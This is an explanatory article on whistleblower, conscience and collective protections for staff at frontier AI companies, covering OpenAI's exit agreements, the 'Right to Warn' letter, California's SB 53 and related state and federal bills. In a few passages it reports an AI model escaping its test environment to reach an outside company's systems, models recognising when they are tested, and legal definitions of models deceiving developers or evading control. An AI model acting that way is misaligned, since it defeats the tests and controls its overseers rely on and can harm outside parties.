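# Labour protections for AI developers: whistleblowing, the right to refuse work and collective rights at frontier AI companies

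## How frontier AI staff are employed, and why they began asking for protection

Labour protections for AI developers are legal or contractual rights that let the people who build the most capable AI systems warn of dangers, refuse work or act together without losing their jobs or savings. The companies that train these systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, are called frontier developers. Their staff can learn of a fault in a model long before any official does, so these protections also matter to people outside the companies. Public debate began in spring 2024, when journalists revealed the terms OpenAI set for departing employees. Since then, California has passed a law on the subject, members of Congress have drafted several bills, and researchers at the largest companies have gained political influence of their own.

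### Who the workers are and what they can see

At frontier AI companies, research scientists devise training methods and run experiments, while engineers build the software and keep the computing clusters running. Safety testers try to make a model misbehave before the company releases it, and a few people study how the company should govern itself. Contractors and outside testers work alongside them and may have access to a model without being employees.

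Their bargaining power differs enormously. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for talent in 2025 pushed pay packages for a tiny elite into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and that scarcity gives these researchers great leverage over their employers. Outside testers have far less leverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that a company can suspend a tester's account.

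These people can all see things that companies seldom publish. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites an index that scored 14 major developers in 2024 on how much they disclosed. The average was 47% for information about risks, 31% for the measures taken against them and 15% for the effects of models once in use. Some disclosure duties have been introduced since, but *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) found in October 2026 that the companies still controlled what reached the public about their safety incidents.

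Two recent examples illustrate what staff may know that outsiders don't. During a cybersecurity evaluation in 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Someone working on the evaluation might have spotted the weakness beforehand, but a regulator who couldn't see the test set-up could hardly have done so. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said it was "just a daily fact of working with these AIs" that models recognise when someone is testing them. If a model behaves differently under test, an outsider who reads only the published score can't tell how far to discount it.

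Insiders also make predictions, as well as reporting what they have seen. Coxon also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later. A listener has to weigh that forecast differently from a test log.

### The terms of their employment

Many frontier AI staff work in the United States, where most employment is at will, meaning that either side can end it at any time, for any reason the law does not forbid or for no reason. A manager who dislikes a researcher's memo can dismiss her the same day. British law, which covers DeepMind's staff in London, requires employers to have a fair reason for dismissing an employee who has served a qualifying period.

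Nearly all staff sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract term that forbids sharing the employer's confidential information. An engineer under an NDA may not, for example, show a journalist the results of an unpublished safety test. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticising the employer at all, so a former employee would breach it by calling the company careless, even based only on newspaper reports. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) relays a *Washington Post* report that many DeepMind staff in London accepted such a clause as a condition of employment. Dozens of them joined an internal discussion of it. It is unclear whether Google could enforce the clause, but one employee thought this didn't matter because its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

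Even people who worry about AI risk disagree about how much harm an ordinary NDA does. In a 2024 thread that simeon_c started on the forum LessWrong, one commenter had signed at least three OpenAI NDAs, one of them just to give a talk at the office, and found them reasonable. The commenter objected far more to non-disparagement agreements. Another replied that people who have signed an NDA rarely know exactly what it covers, so they share almost nothing about the company.

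Business Insider notes that equity (shares, or rights to shares) often makes up most of a technology worker's pay, in exchange for a lower starting salary. Equity vests once the employee has worked at the company long enough to earn it. Coxon said this takes six months at Anthropic; he left after four, so he received none. People in the industry generally regard vested equity as belonging to them, like last year's salary.

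Shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash, however, because there is no open market for them. Staff wait for the company to list on a stock exchange or to hold a tender offer, a company-approved sale of their shares. Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, reports that Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 with about $700,000 in shares, which he cannot sell until the company has gone public and a further lock-up period has passed. He advised his former colleagues to sell in a tender offer if they were eligible. The company controls its tender offers, which gives it power over staff even after they resign.

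Retaliation is any penalty, such as dismissal, demotion or the loss of pay or equity, that an employer imposes because someone made a report the law protects. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which a former engineer alleges that xAI dismissed him for raising safety concerns. Whether such a dismissal is unlawful depends on whether the employee had made a protected disclosure, meaning a report for which the law forbids punishment. Bommasani and colleagues find that existing laws tend to protect a report only if it concerns the right kind of subject and goes through the right channel. An employee who tells a newspaper that a legal model frightens her may well meet neither condition, whereas one who tells the proper agency that her company falsified a filing required by law will usually meet both.

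### OpenAI's exit agreements

The affair that brought these terms to public notice began with OpenAI's exit documents. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, later admitted that they had included a threat to equity since 2019. OpenAI gave departing employees a release to sign, with an NDA and a non-disparagement clause that would last for life. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed breached it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

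An OpenAI separation letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep their shares. In at least two cases the documents expired after seven days, leaving little time to find a lawyer and get advice. One man sought legal counsel and declined to sign. OpenAI then stopped warning him that it could cancel his equity and instead told him that he would not be eligible for future tender offers. He would have kept his shares but with no way to sell them while the company stayed private.

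Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher. He resigned two years later, having lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". He refused to sign. Sayidali and colleagues valued the equity at stake at nearly $2 million. Kokotajlo estimated in the LessWrong thread that it made up about 85% of his family's net worth, with the equity included in that total. He explained that he wanted to remain able to criticise the company, though he was not yet sure what he would want to say.

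On 17 May 2024 the news outlet Vox published *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024), which made the terms public. The report came in the same week that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling future superhuman systems, resigned, and it offered an explanation for why former staff had said so little. Piper wrote that NDAs are common in Silicon Valley, but that it is uncommon to put vested equity at risk over one. OpenAI answered that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the exit papers had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation" and said he had not known of it.

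That account came into doubt four days later, on 22 May, when Vox published leaked company documents. Business Insider reported that one of them, dated 10 April 2023, bore Altman's signature, and Gizmodo took the leak to suggest that he had known about the provision after all. Altman may not have read every clause he signed, but his signature makes it hard to regard the provision as something junior staff had slipped into the forms.

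OpenAI retreated on 23 May. In a memo to former employees, quoted by NBC Los Angeles (2024), the company said it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, "regardless of whether you executed the Agreement". Under that wording, Kokotajlo should have kept his shares. The company also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from the clauses they had signed, unless the clause was mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described this as a release for a majority of past employees. OpenAI made no firm commitment about tender offers, but a spokesperson said that former staff had historically been able to sell at the same price as everyone else and that the company did not expect this to change.

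No court had ordered any of it. Sayidali and colleagues credit the press coverage and judge that the law gave Kokotajlo little protection. Whistleblowers did, however, ask the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, to investigate, according to The Information.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, twelve days after the retreat, current and former employees of frontier companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), a letter that widened the complaint from one company's exit papers to the whole industry. TIME counted thirteen signatories, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign openly. The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey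 Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

The argument for protection is that AI companies know a great deal they do not publish about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work. They also have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and in 2024 they had only weak duties to tell governments anything. On this view, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account until effective oversight exists, but confidentiality agreements stop them from raising concerns with anyone except the company. Ordinary whistleblower law does not help, because it deals with illegal conduct and many of the risks "are not yet regulated".

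That last step matters most, and other authors support it. Bommasani and colleagues describe a developer that releases a model without following its own safety policy. The release may be dangerous without breaking any law, in which case an employee who reports it has no legal violation to point to. Sayidali and colleagues, writing in August 2026, imagine an employee who had foreseen the escape of OpenAI's model from its test environment and warned a government body. They could not say with confidence that existing law would have protected that person.

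The signatories asked the companies for four commitments:

1. to make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism of the company over risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits;
2. to provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise;
3. to support open criticism, including criticism made in public, so long as trade secrets stay safe;
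4. not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The commitment on confidential information is the most demanding for a company, and the signatories qualified it. They accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous channel once one exists, but wanted staff to remain free to go to the public until then. They did not settle who decides whether a channel is adequate, or when it has failed, and an employer and an employee in a dispute are unlikely to agree on either point. There is also some tension in Hilton and colleagues addressing all their requests to the companies, since they doubted that the companies' own governance arrangements could overcome the financial incentives.

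Sceptics noted how little the group alleged. According to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, Kokotajlo's one specific complaint to the press was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it at the time, and OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record. Platformer acknowledged that the agreements might explain why the group alleged so little, but outsiders could not tell whether the signatories had little to report or were keeping to their contracts.

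### Five protections

AI staff in late 2026 are no longer in the position the letter described. Curi reports that more than 1,000 employees backed a single petition on pacing AI development, and that researchers helped to move OpenAI towards supporting regulation. Staff may still need legal protection, because this influence belongs mostly to those whom a rival would readily hire, and even then it has limits. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, a decision they contest (Dent, 2026, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*).

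Five kinds of protection are now under discussion, and a single case can involve all of them. Suppose a tester finds that a new model hides some of its abilities, and her managers plan to release it anyway. If she reports the finding to a government agency, she needs a law against retaliation. If her contract forbids criticism, or her shares depend on the company's goodwill, she also needs freedom from those terms. If she prefers to settle the matter inside the company, she needs a channel that bypasses her manager and reaches someone with a duty to respond. If she wants to stay out of the release without reporting anything, she needs a conscience clause, which is a right to refuse particular work on moral grounds without penalty. And if forty colleagues agree with her and want to write a joint letter or form a union, they need legal protection for acting as a group.

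Any one of these rights may do little for an employee without the others. Refusing dangerous work keeps her conscience clear, but a colleague can take over the task and nobody outside the company will hear of the danger. An internal reporting channel does little good if the people who receive her report have already approved the release. A law against retaliation lets her sue after she has lost her job, which is a poor prospect if her savings are in shares she can't sell. If she is a contractor, the law may not cover her. Bommasani and colleagues leave open whether it should, since wider coverage improves accountability but costs companies more to administer.

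Kokotajlo faced this difficulty himself. He kept the right to criticise OpenAI by refusing to sign an exit agreement, and he told reporters that the company was "recklessly racing". But a profile in TIME noted that he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined, so he could give his opinion of the company but not the confidential evidence behind it.

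## What US law protects today, including California's frontier AI law

The United States has no single federal statute that protects whistleblowers in private companies. It has many narrower ones, and each protects an employee only if it covers her industry, her employer and the kind of wrong she wants to report. If none does, the ordinary at-will rule applies and the company may dismiss her. If Kokotajlo had wanted to give officials the confidential evidence behind his opinion of OpenAI, he would first have had to find a statute that covered the disclosure.

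### Laws built around illegal conduct

Congress wrote the two best-known of these statutes with finance in mind. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 mainly protects staff of publicly traded companies who report fraud on shareholders. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects people who tell the Securities and Exchange Commission about breaches of securities law. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, notes that an employee who wins under Sarbanes-Oxley can recover her position, her seniority and her lost pay with interest, and that Dodd-Frank sets no minimum amount of harm. Either act might help a researcher who learned that her company had lied to investors about a safety test, but not one whose company was about to do something reckless and had told no lies.

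Whistleblower laws are stronger in some industries where accidents kill people. In December 2025 the San Francisco Public Press, a local nonprofit newsroom, compared the federal statutes for aviation, motor vehicles and railways and reported that they cover contractors as well as employees and protect reports of safety hazards, not only legal violations. By that account, a railway worker who reports a signal they think is dangerous is protected without having to identify a rule it breaks. Congress has not passed a comparable law for AI, though members have proposed one.

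States fill part of the gap. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in every industry who report to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the report reveals a violation of the law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies two omissions that matter for frontier developers. The section does not cover contractors, whom these companies often rely on to probe models for weaknesses, or dangers that break no law.

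Luskin argues that judge-made law in California already gives AI staff significant rights, because employees can sue if their dismissal violates public policy. This may help some of them, but the courts generally expect the policy to rest on a constitution, a statute or a regulation. An employee who had warned of a new danger that broke no law would again have to find a law to support her claim.

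New York has a broader general law. Until 2021, according to the business newspaper CNYBJ, private-sector employees had to show an actual violation that also created a danger. Now they need only a reasonable belief, and they may report either a violation or "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The law firm Lieff Cabraser (2021) says the amended law also covers former employees and independent contractors, and gives workers more time to sue and better remedies. LawAI reads it as covering a serious danger to even one person. The amendment applies to workers of every kind and covers the reports that the "Right to Warn" signatories thought ordinary whistleblower law left out.

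### Who can use SB 53

California then passed a law specifically for frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of it concerns what AI companies must publish. Its last part added sections 1107 to 1107.2, which concern the companies' staff, to the Labor Code.

The act applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places extra duties on large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including their affiliates', exceeds $500 million. Outsiders can't always tell who qualifies. On 26 January 2026 LawAI could name only xAI and OpenAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one, although the Public Press had already described Anthropic as subject to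 the law. Newer models have very probably added companies to LawAI's list. By January 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions, favouring ones that people outside the companies can check.

The strongest protection belongs to a covered employee, whom the California Legislature defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

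- someone gets at, alters or copies a model's weights (the numbers that training has set) without permission, and this leads to death, injury or loss of property;
- a catastrophic risk comes to pass and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, which kills or injures someone;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

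The number of people this covers is uncertain. LawAI explains that a court could read it to include anyone who works on information security, since they help protect the weights from theft, or could limit it to the few members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risk. The Labor Code's definition of a critical safety incident favours the security staff because it includes theft of weights that causes death, injury or loss of property, whereas the definition elsewhere in the act requires death or injury.

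Other employees keep their rights under section 1102.5, which now covers more kinds of report because SB 53 turned several voluntary practices into legal duties. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Frontier developers of any size must publish a report with each new model, notify the state of a critical safety incident within 15 days, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Any employee with reasonable cause to believe that her company has broken one of these rules may report it. For example, a large developer now breaks Californian law if it releases a model in breach of its published framework, the case that worried Bommasani and colleagues, and a receptionist who reports the breach to the authorities is protected.

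### What they may report, and to whom

A covered employee, like her colleagues, may report a violation of the act. She may also report that her company is creating a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", but only if the danger results from a catastrophic risk. The quoted wording matches New York's standard except for the order of the adjectives, but the catastrophic-risk requirement makes this standard much narrower.

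A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's work on a model, or its storage, use or release of one, will materially contribute to either of two outcomes. One is death or serious injury for more than 50 people; the other is more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

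- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something else unsupervised that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form without a model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm done by a model together with other software if the model did not materially contribute. Under Section 1107.2, a fall in the value of shares is not loss of property, so an employee can't count predicted stock market losses toward the $1 billion figure. However, the Labor Code part refers to foundation models, a wider class than the frontier models in the rest of the act, so a covered employee may also warn about a smaller model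 at the same company.

Under California's frontier AI law, a covered employee may report a danger arising from a risk, and the text does not require her to wait for the harm. The Public Press reported that the law mostly protects staff only after someone has been hurt, but that seems to be a misreading. The law's list of critical safety incidents, most of which involve past harm, determines which employees are covered, not what they may report.

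She may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. She may also use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. Luskin finds it unclear whether a member of Congress is a federal authority, and whether "Attorney General" means California's or the country's. The second question matters little, because the US Attorney General would be a federal authority anyway. Journalists are not on the list, and LawAI notes that the act does not expressly protect going public, even when danger is imminent.

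### The internal channel and the remedies

Large frontier developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken in response, so it needs a way to contact people without knowing their names. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. This regular notice makes it harder for directors to claim later that they didn't know about staff concerns.

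LawAI points out that the act lets an employee use the internal channel if she believes in good faith that something is wrong, but protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause to believe it. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could use the channel as the act intends, lose her anonymity and have no claim under the section if the company retaliates. The act also does not forbid a company from trying to work out who sent an anonymous report, which may not be difficult if the safety team is small.

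Frontier developers must tell covered employees about these rights. They can either display a notice in the workplace and give equivalent notice to new and remote staff, or give every covered employee a written notice each year and ensure that each one acknowledges it. They may not enter into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure.

An employee can sue a company that retaliates against her. The National Law Review contrasts this with the transparency rules, which only the Attorney General can enforce. If a tester reports a danger and receives a damaging performance review three weeks later, she has to show that her report was probably a contributing factor. The company, which holds the personnel files, then has the heavier burden of proving, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have given her the same review for legitimate, independent reasons.

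She can also ask a court for an early order to stop the retaliation while her case continues. To get one, she must show reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law. The judge must also consider whether the company's conduct would deter other covered employees from speaking up. The order stays in force during any appeal. If she wins her case, the court may order the company to pay her legal fees.

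The act is weaker on financial remedies and penalties. Luskin objects that it does not spell out back pay, compensation or punitive damages, as whistleblower laws usually do, and she expects companies to litigate over what is available. LawAI is more confident that a successful plaintiff would receive damages, and the act does say that its remedies add to those in other laws. Both agree that the text could be clearer. LawAI puts the maximum fine for retaliation at $10,000 per violation. The maximum for a large developer that fails to publish a required document is $1 million, a hundred times as much.

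The act gives the Attorney General a limited role in handling reports. The office may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after giving serious weight to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027 it must also produce an anonymised annual summary. The act does not require the office to investigate, and LawAI doubts that the office has a clear mandate to intervene when the company has broken no law. The act also yields to federal law, and to the terms of a developer's contract with a federal agency where the act and the contract strictly conflict.

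### How the bill shrank

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had proposed a broader bill, *SB 1047*, the year before. It would have protected employees who told the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner that a model posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". According to the Public Press, it also covered contractors, advisers and board members. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after 165 industry opponents lobbied against it, and then commissioned the expert report by Bommasani and colleagues.

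SB 53 began with wide coverage too. Early drafts protected contractors, board members and corporate officers. In its analysis of an early version, the California Senate Judiciary Committee reasoned that the models are complex and opaque and that regulators do little to oversee them, so experts who warn about them need stronger protection. Amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 narrowed the group protected when warning of catastrophic risk to the present covered employees, and added the exclusion for lawful federal activity. Ganz and Koch write in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that last-minute changes also removed protection for outside evaluation organisations. By then, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch".

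Although other changes to SB 53 reduced protection, the enacted law has a lower casualty threshold than the first draft. That draft, which the AI Whistleblower Initiative reviewed in *Some Thoughts on SB 53*, applied to risks of at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The enacted threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

It is unclear who asked for the cuts. Wiener's staff acknowledged discussions with TechNet, a trade group that represents AI companies, and said Anthropic had given technical assistance before it publicly supported the bill. Wiener told the Public Press that he could not remember the details of the amendments. His office would not name the people involved, and the Senate Rules Committee withheld any direct correspondence. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, gave the clearest explanation. He said that companies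 had pressed Wiener's team to consider the damage insiders could do by revealing proprietary information, and that if too many people had protection, more of them would use it unfairly.

### Too narrow, or a workable start?

Gandhi's argument applies poorly to SB 53, though it is worth considering because a company that can't trust its staff with secrets will tell fewer of them about its safety problems. The law protects reports to managers and officials, not to newspapers or competitors. Covered employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Attorney General must consider trade secrets before sharing them. With those limits, extending the protections to contractors or ordinary engineers would expose companies to less risk than the lobbying implied.

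A better argument for the narrow group is that its members' reports should be better informed, because, as LawAI accepts, the people responsible for safety incidents are often the best placed to judge a risk. That helps officials who have little time and even less expertise. But the argument relies on the danger being visible to the people whose job is to look for it, and a cluster engineer might notice unexplained network traffic long before the safety team hears about it. The Signals Network, which supports technology whistleblowers and had backed an early draft, told the Public Press that the narrower definition threatened accountability in an industry with few other rules.

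Critics have a stronger case against the threshold. An employee needs only reasonable cause for her belief, a standard LawAI considers friendly to whistleblowers, and she does not have to turn out to be right. But she must still judge the size of a disaster that has not happened, from a technology with little accident history, knowing that her job may depend on the estimate. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, another early supporter, overstated the difficulty slightly when she said that to qualify "someone has to have a crystal ball". LawAI points out that the wording seems to exclude a risk of 49 deaths. Hundreds of deaths might also fall outside it if they happened separately over several months, because they would not come from a single incident. The risk of a cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out does not count at any scale.

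According to Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law*, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig would simplify the rules by protecting anyone who reports in good faith. This would remove the mismatch with the internal channel, but the act's threshold would remain. An employee who honestly believed that 20 people might die could still have nothing the act allows her to report. New York's general law avoids this problem because it sets no number.

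Luskin also objects to the federal exclusion. She notes that nuclear tests in Nevada were lawful federal activity and still damaged people's health. The exclusion could matter particularly for frontier developers, since the Department of Defense announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025.

Ganz and Koch, who work on AI whistleblowing professionally, defend the act with reservations. They call the rights of covered employees unprecedented and think California deserves credit for them. But they are troubled that the act requires companies to publish summaries of their risk assessments and not to report a specific new danger before it does harm. Reporting such dangers is left to individuals, who may lose their careers over it. Outside evaluators would be well placed to help because they face fewer conflicts of interest, but non-disclosure agreements can still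 prevent them from speaking. Ganz and Koch want the state's Office of Emergency Services to demand much more detail in the reports it receives from companies, so that fewer employees have to come forward.

SB 53 is new in that it gives officials a written account of what a company has promised to do about catastrophic risk, and gives the whole workforce a protected way to tell them when the company breaks that promise. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) had recommended whistleblower protection to the state on similar grounds, as a light-touch measure that helps government enforce the law and learn about risks. Wiener called SB 53 "a very bold new step" and the first law he knew of to protect warnings about practices that break no law, but New York had protected such warnings in 2021, and several federal transport statutes had done so earlier.

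### What is known of the first year

Very little evidence has emerged about how staff have used the act. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official listing of reports that agencies owe the legislature, shows that the Attorney General's first summary is due on 1 January 2027 and has not yet been filed. The underlying reports are exempt from public records requests, so until the summary is published the public can't tell how many there are, if any.

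The state has at least had to prepare for them. Soon after the act passed, the Attorney General's office announced that it was hiring an AI expert. Ganz and Koch think this could be the law's most important effect, because insiders have so little faith in officials. They cite a survey in which every respondent from a frontier lab was "not very confident" or "not confident at all" that government would understand their concerns and act on them. Koch's organisation, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, conducted the survey, and respondents may well be more worried than their colleagues. Even so, the unanimous result suggests that legal protection alone won't persuade many insiders to report their concerns to the government.

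By November 2026 the dangers had become less hypothetical. In *Trust but Verify*, a report on SB 53 after its first year, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) note that models have since exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. They call the act "a critical first step" and want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

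### New York, Illinois and Connecticut

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, does not protect whistleblowers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state has since amended it to follow California's template, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine confirms in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the amended version has no whistleblower provisions. Staff in New York rely instead on the state's general law, which gives them wider protection for warnings about danger than their colleagues in California have, even under SB 53, California's frontier AI law. However, they do not get SB 53's anonymous channel or its quarterly reports to directors.

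Illinois followed California much more closely. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026, and its whistleblower rules start on 1 January 2027. Its definitions of covered employee and catastrophic risk are almost word for word the same as California's, so most of the criticisms of California's law apply here too. SB 53 already requires the anonymous internal process, monthly updates and quarterly summaries that Davis Wright Tremaine presents as Illinois's improvements on California. The two laws differ mainly in two ways. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, Illinois also amended its general Whistleblower Act to protect good-faith reports that a company has violated the new law, which is Lessig's standard rather than California's. From 2028, large developers in Illinois must also pay for an annual independent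 audit, so auditors as well as employees will see whether a company keeps to its framework.

Connecticut's law was due to start taking effect on 1 October 2026 (Faegre Drinker, *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation*, 2026). It protects people who already count as whistleblowers under state law, and employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. Ogletree Deakins describes the second group as "any employee", whereas Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) limits it to those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing catastrophic risks. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026) refers to "certain other employees", which supports the narrower reading. Large developers must have an internal reporting process by January 2027.

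### One engineer, several answers

Suppose a large frontier developer in San Francisco plans to test a new model's hacking skills on Monday. On the Thursday before, an engineer notices that the test machines can reach the internet through a server that supplies software packages. She thinks the model could get out that way and damage the systems of an outside company that hosts data for thousands of customers. No law forbids the test, and the developer's published framework does not address the point. She wants to warn the Attorney General before Monday. Whether she can do so safely depends on her job, the harm she expects and the state she works in.

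| The engineer's position | She expects $20 million of damage and nobody hurt | She expects hospitals to lose their systems, with more than 50 people seriously hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tester employed in California | Unprotected | Protected |
| Security engineer employed in California | Unprotected | Unclear |
| Product engineer employed in California | Unprotected | Probably unprotected |
| Contractor in California | Unprotected | Probably unprotected |
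| Any of these in New York | Doubtful | Protected |

SB 53's definition covers a model that escapes its test environment, because the model has evaded its developer's control. It also covers a cyberattack that the model then carries out on another company unsupervised. But the case in the first column is too small to qualify, because $20 million is a fiftieth of the threshold. Even the tester whose job is to contain the model therefore has no protection under the act if she reports what she has found.

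If she expects $2 billion of damage but no injuries, it is unclear whether the act protects her. The risk is now catastrophic, but the act protects warnings of a danger to "public health or safety" resulting from such a risk, and the company's lawyers could argue that lost data endangers neither. A danger to hospital patients would easily qualify. New York's law contains the same phrase, which is why the bottom row is also uncertain.

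In the second column, the tester needs evidence that would give a reasonable person cause for concern. A network diagram, a log from an earlier test in which the model exploited a similar server and a list of the hospitals that use the hosting company might be enough. The product engineer could have the same three documents and still fall outside SB 53 because of her job. She could pass them to the tester, who could report them with protection, but the act would not protect the product engineer for passing them on. The contractor's best hope in California is to persuade a court that she was really an employee, which LawAI thinks possible for someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract. From January 2027, the answers for engineers in Illinois will be much the same as in California.

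Suppose instead that the developer's framework had promised an independent check of the network before any such test, and managers had skipped it to save time. The test would then violate SB 53. All three employees in California could report the violation to the Attorney General, however small the expected damage, but the contractor still could not.

Or suppose nobody reports anything, the test goes ahead, and the model causes $20 million in damage. The developer may have no duty to tell the state, because the loss of control injured nobody. An employee who reported the company's silence would then have no violation to cite, unless the model had deceived its developer in a way that made the event a critical safety incident. But if the company announced that the model had never left the test environment, it might well have made a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, and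 any employee with good reason to think so could report that.

SB 53's protection also depends on who receives the report. In the hospital case, the law protects the tester if she goes to her manager, the Attorney General or a federal authority, but not if she calls the hosting company, whose own engineers might be able to close the hole before Monday.

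## The federal bills to protect AI whistleblowers

A federal statute could give AI staff the same rights in every state, and members of Congress have proposed three versions of one. The first was the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced on 15 May with the Democrat Chris Coons and four other senators, two from each party. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, sponsored a companion bill in the House, H.R.3460. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. That same month, Obernolte included a differently worded version in a long draft law on AI.

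Coons argued in the press release *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) that technology companies know far more about the risks of their products than regulators, independent researchers or the public do. Twenty-two groups, including the Center for Democracy & Technology and the National Employment Law Project, backed the bill in a letter to Bill Cassidy, chair of the Senate committee responsible for it. Senator Chuck Grassley's office publicised the letter, in which the groups wrote that insiders in Silicon Valley had often exposed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal". As of June 2026, the bill had not moved since it reached that committee on the day it was introduced, according to Legisletter's tracking page *S. 1792*.

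### What the Senate bill would protect

The bill protects reports about an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability". An AI violation is either of two things:

- a breach of federal law, including federal rules, that is related to the development, deployment or use of AI or happens in the course of it;
- a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

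An AI security vulnerability is a lapse in security that could let someone, such as a foreign government, acquire state-of-the-art AI by theft or other means. A badly protected server holding a frontier model's weights would qualify even if nobody had stolen them. A model that broke out of its test environment by itself might not qualify, because the definition concerns acquisition by a person.

None of these definitions contains a minimum number of deaths, a sum of money or an amount of computing power. The bill also defines AI broadly enough to cover most machine learning, but exempts common products with embedded AI, such as word processors. A hospital that uses a diagnostic model would have to obey the law, as would OpenAI.

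The bill protects current and former employees and independent contractors. They may report to the Attorney General, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, they may report to a supervisor or to anyone they reasonably believe has the authority to investigate or fix the problem. The bill also covers people who testify or help in an official investigation.

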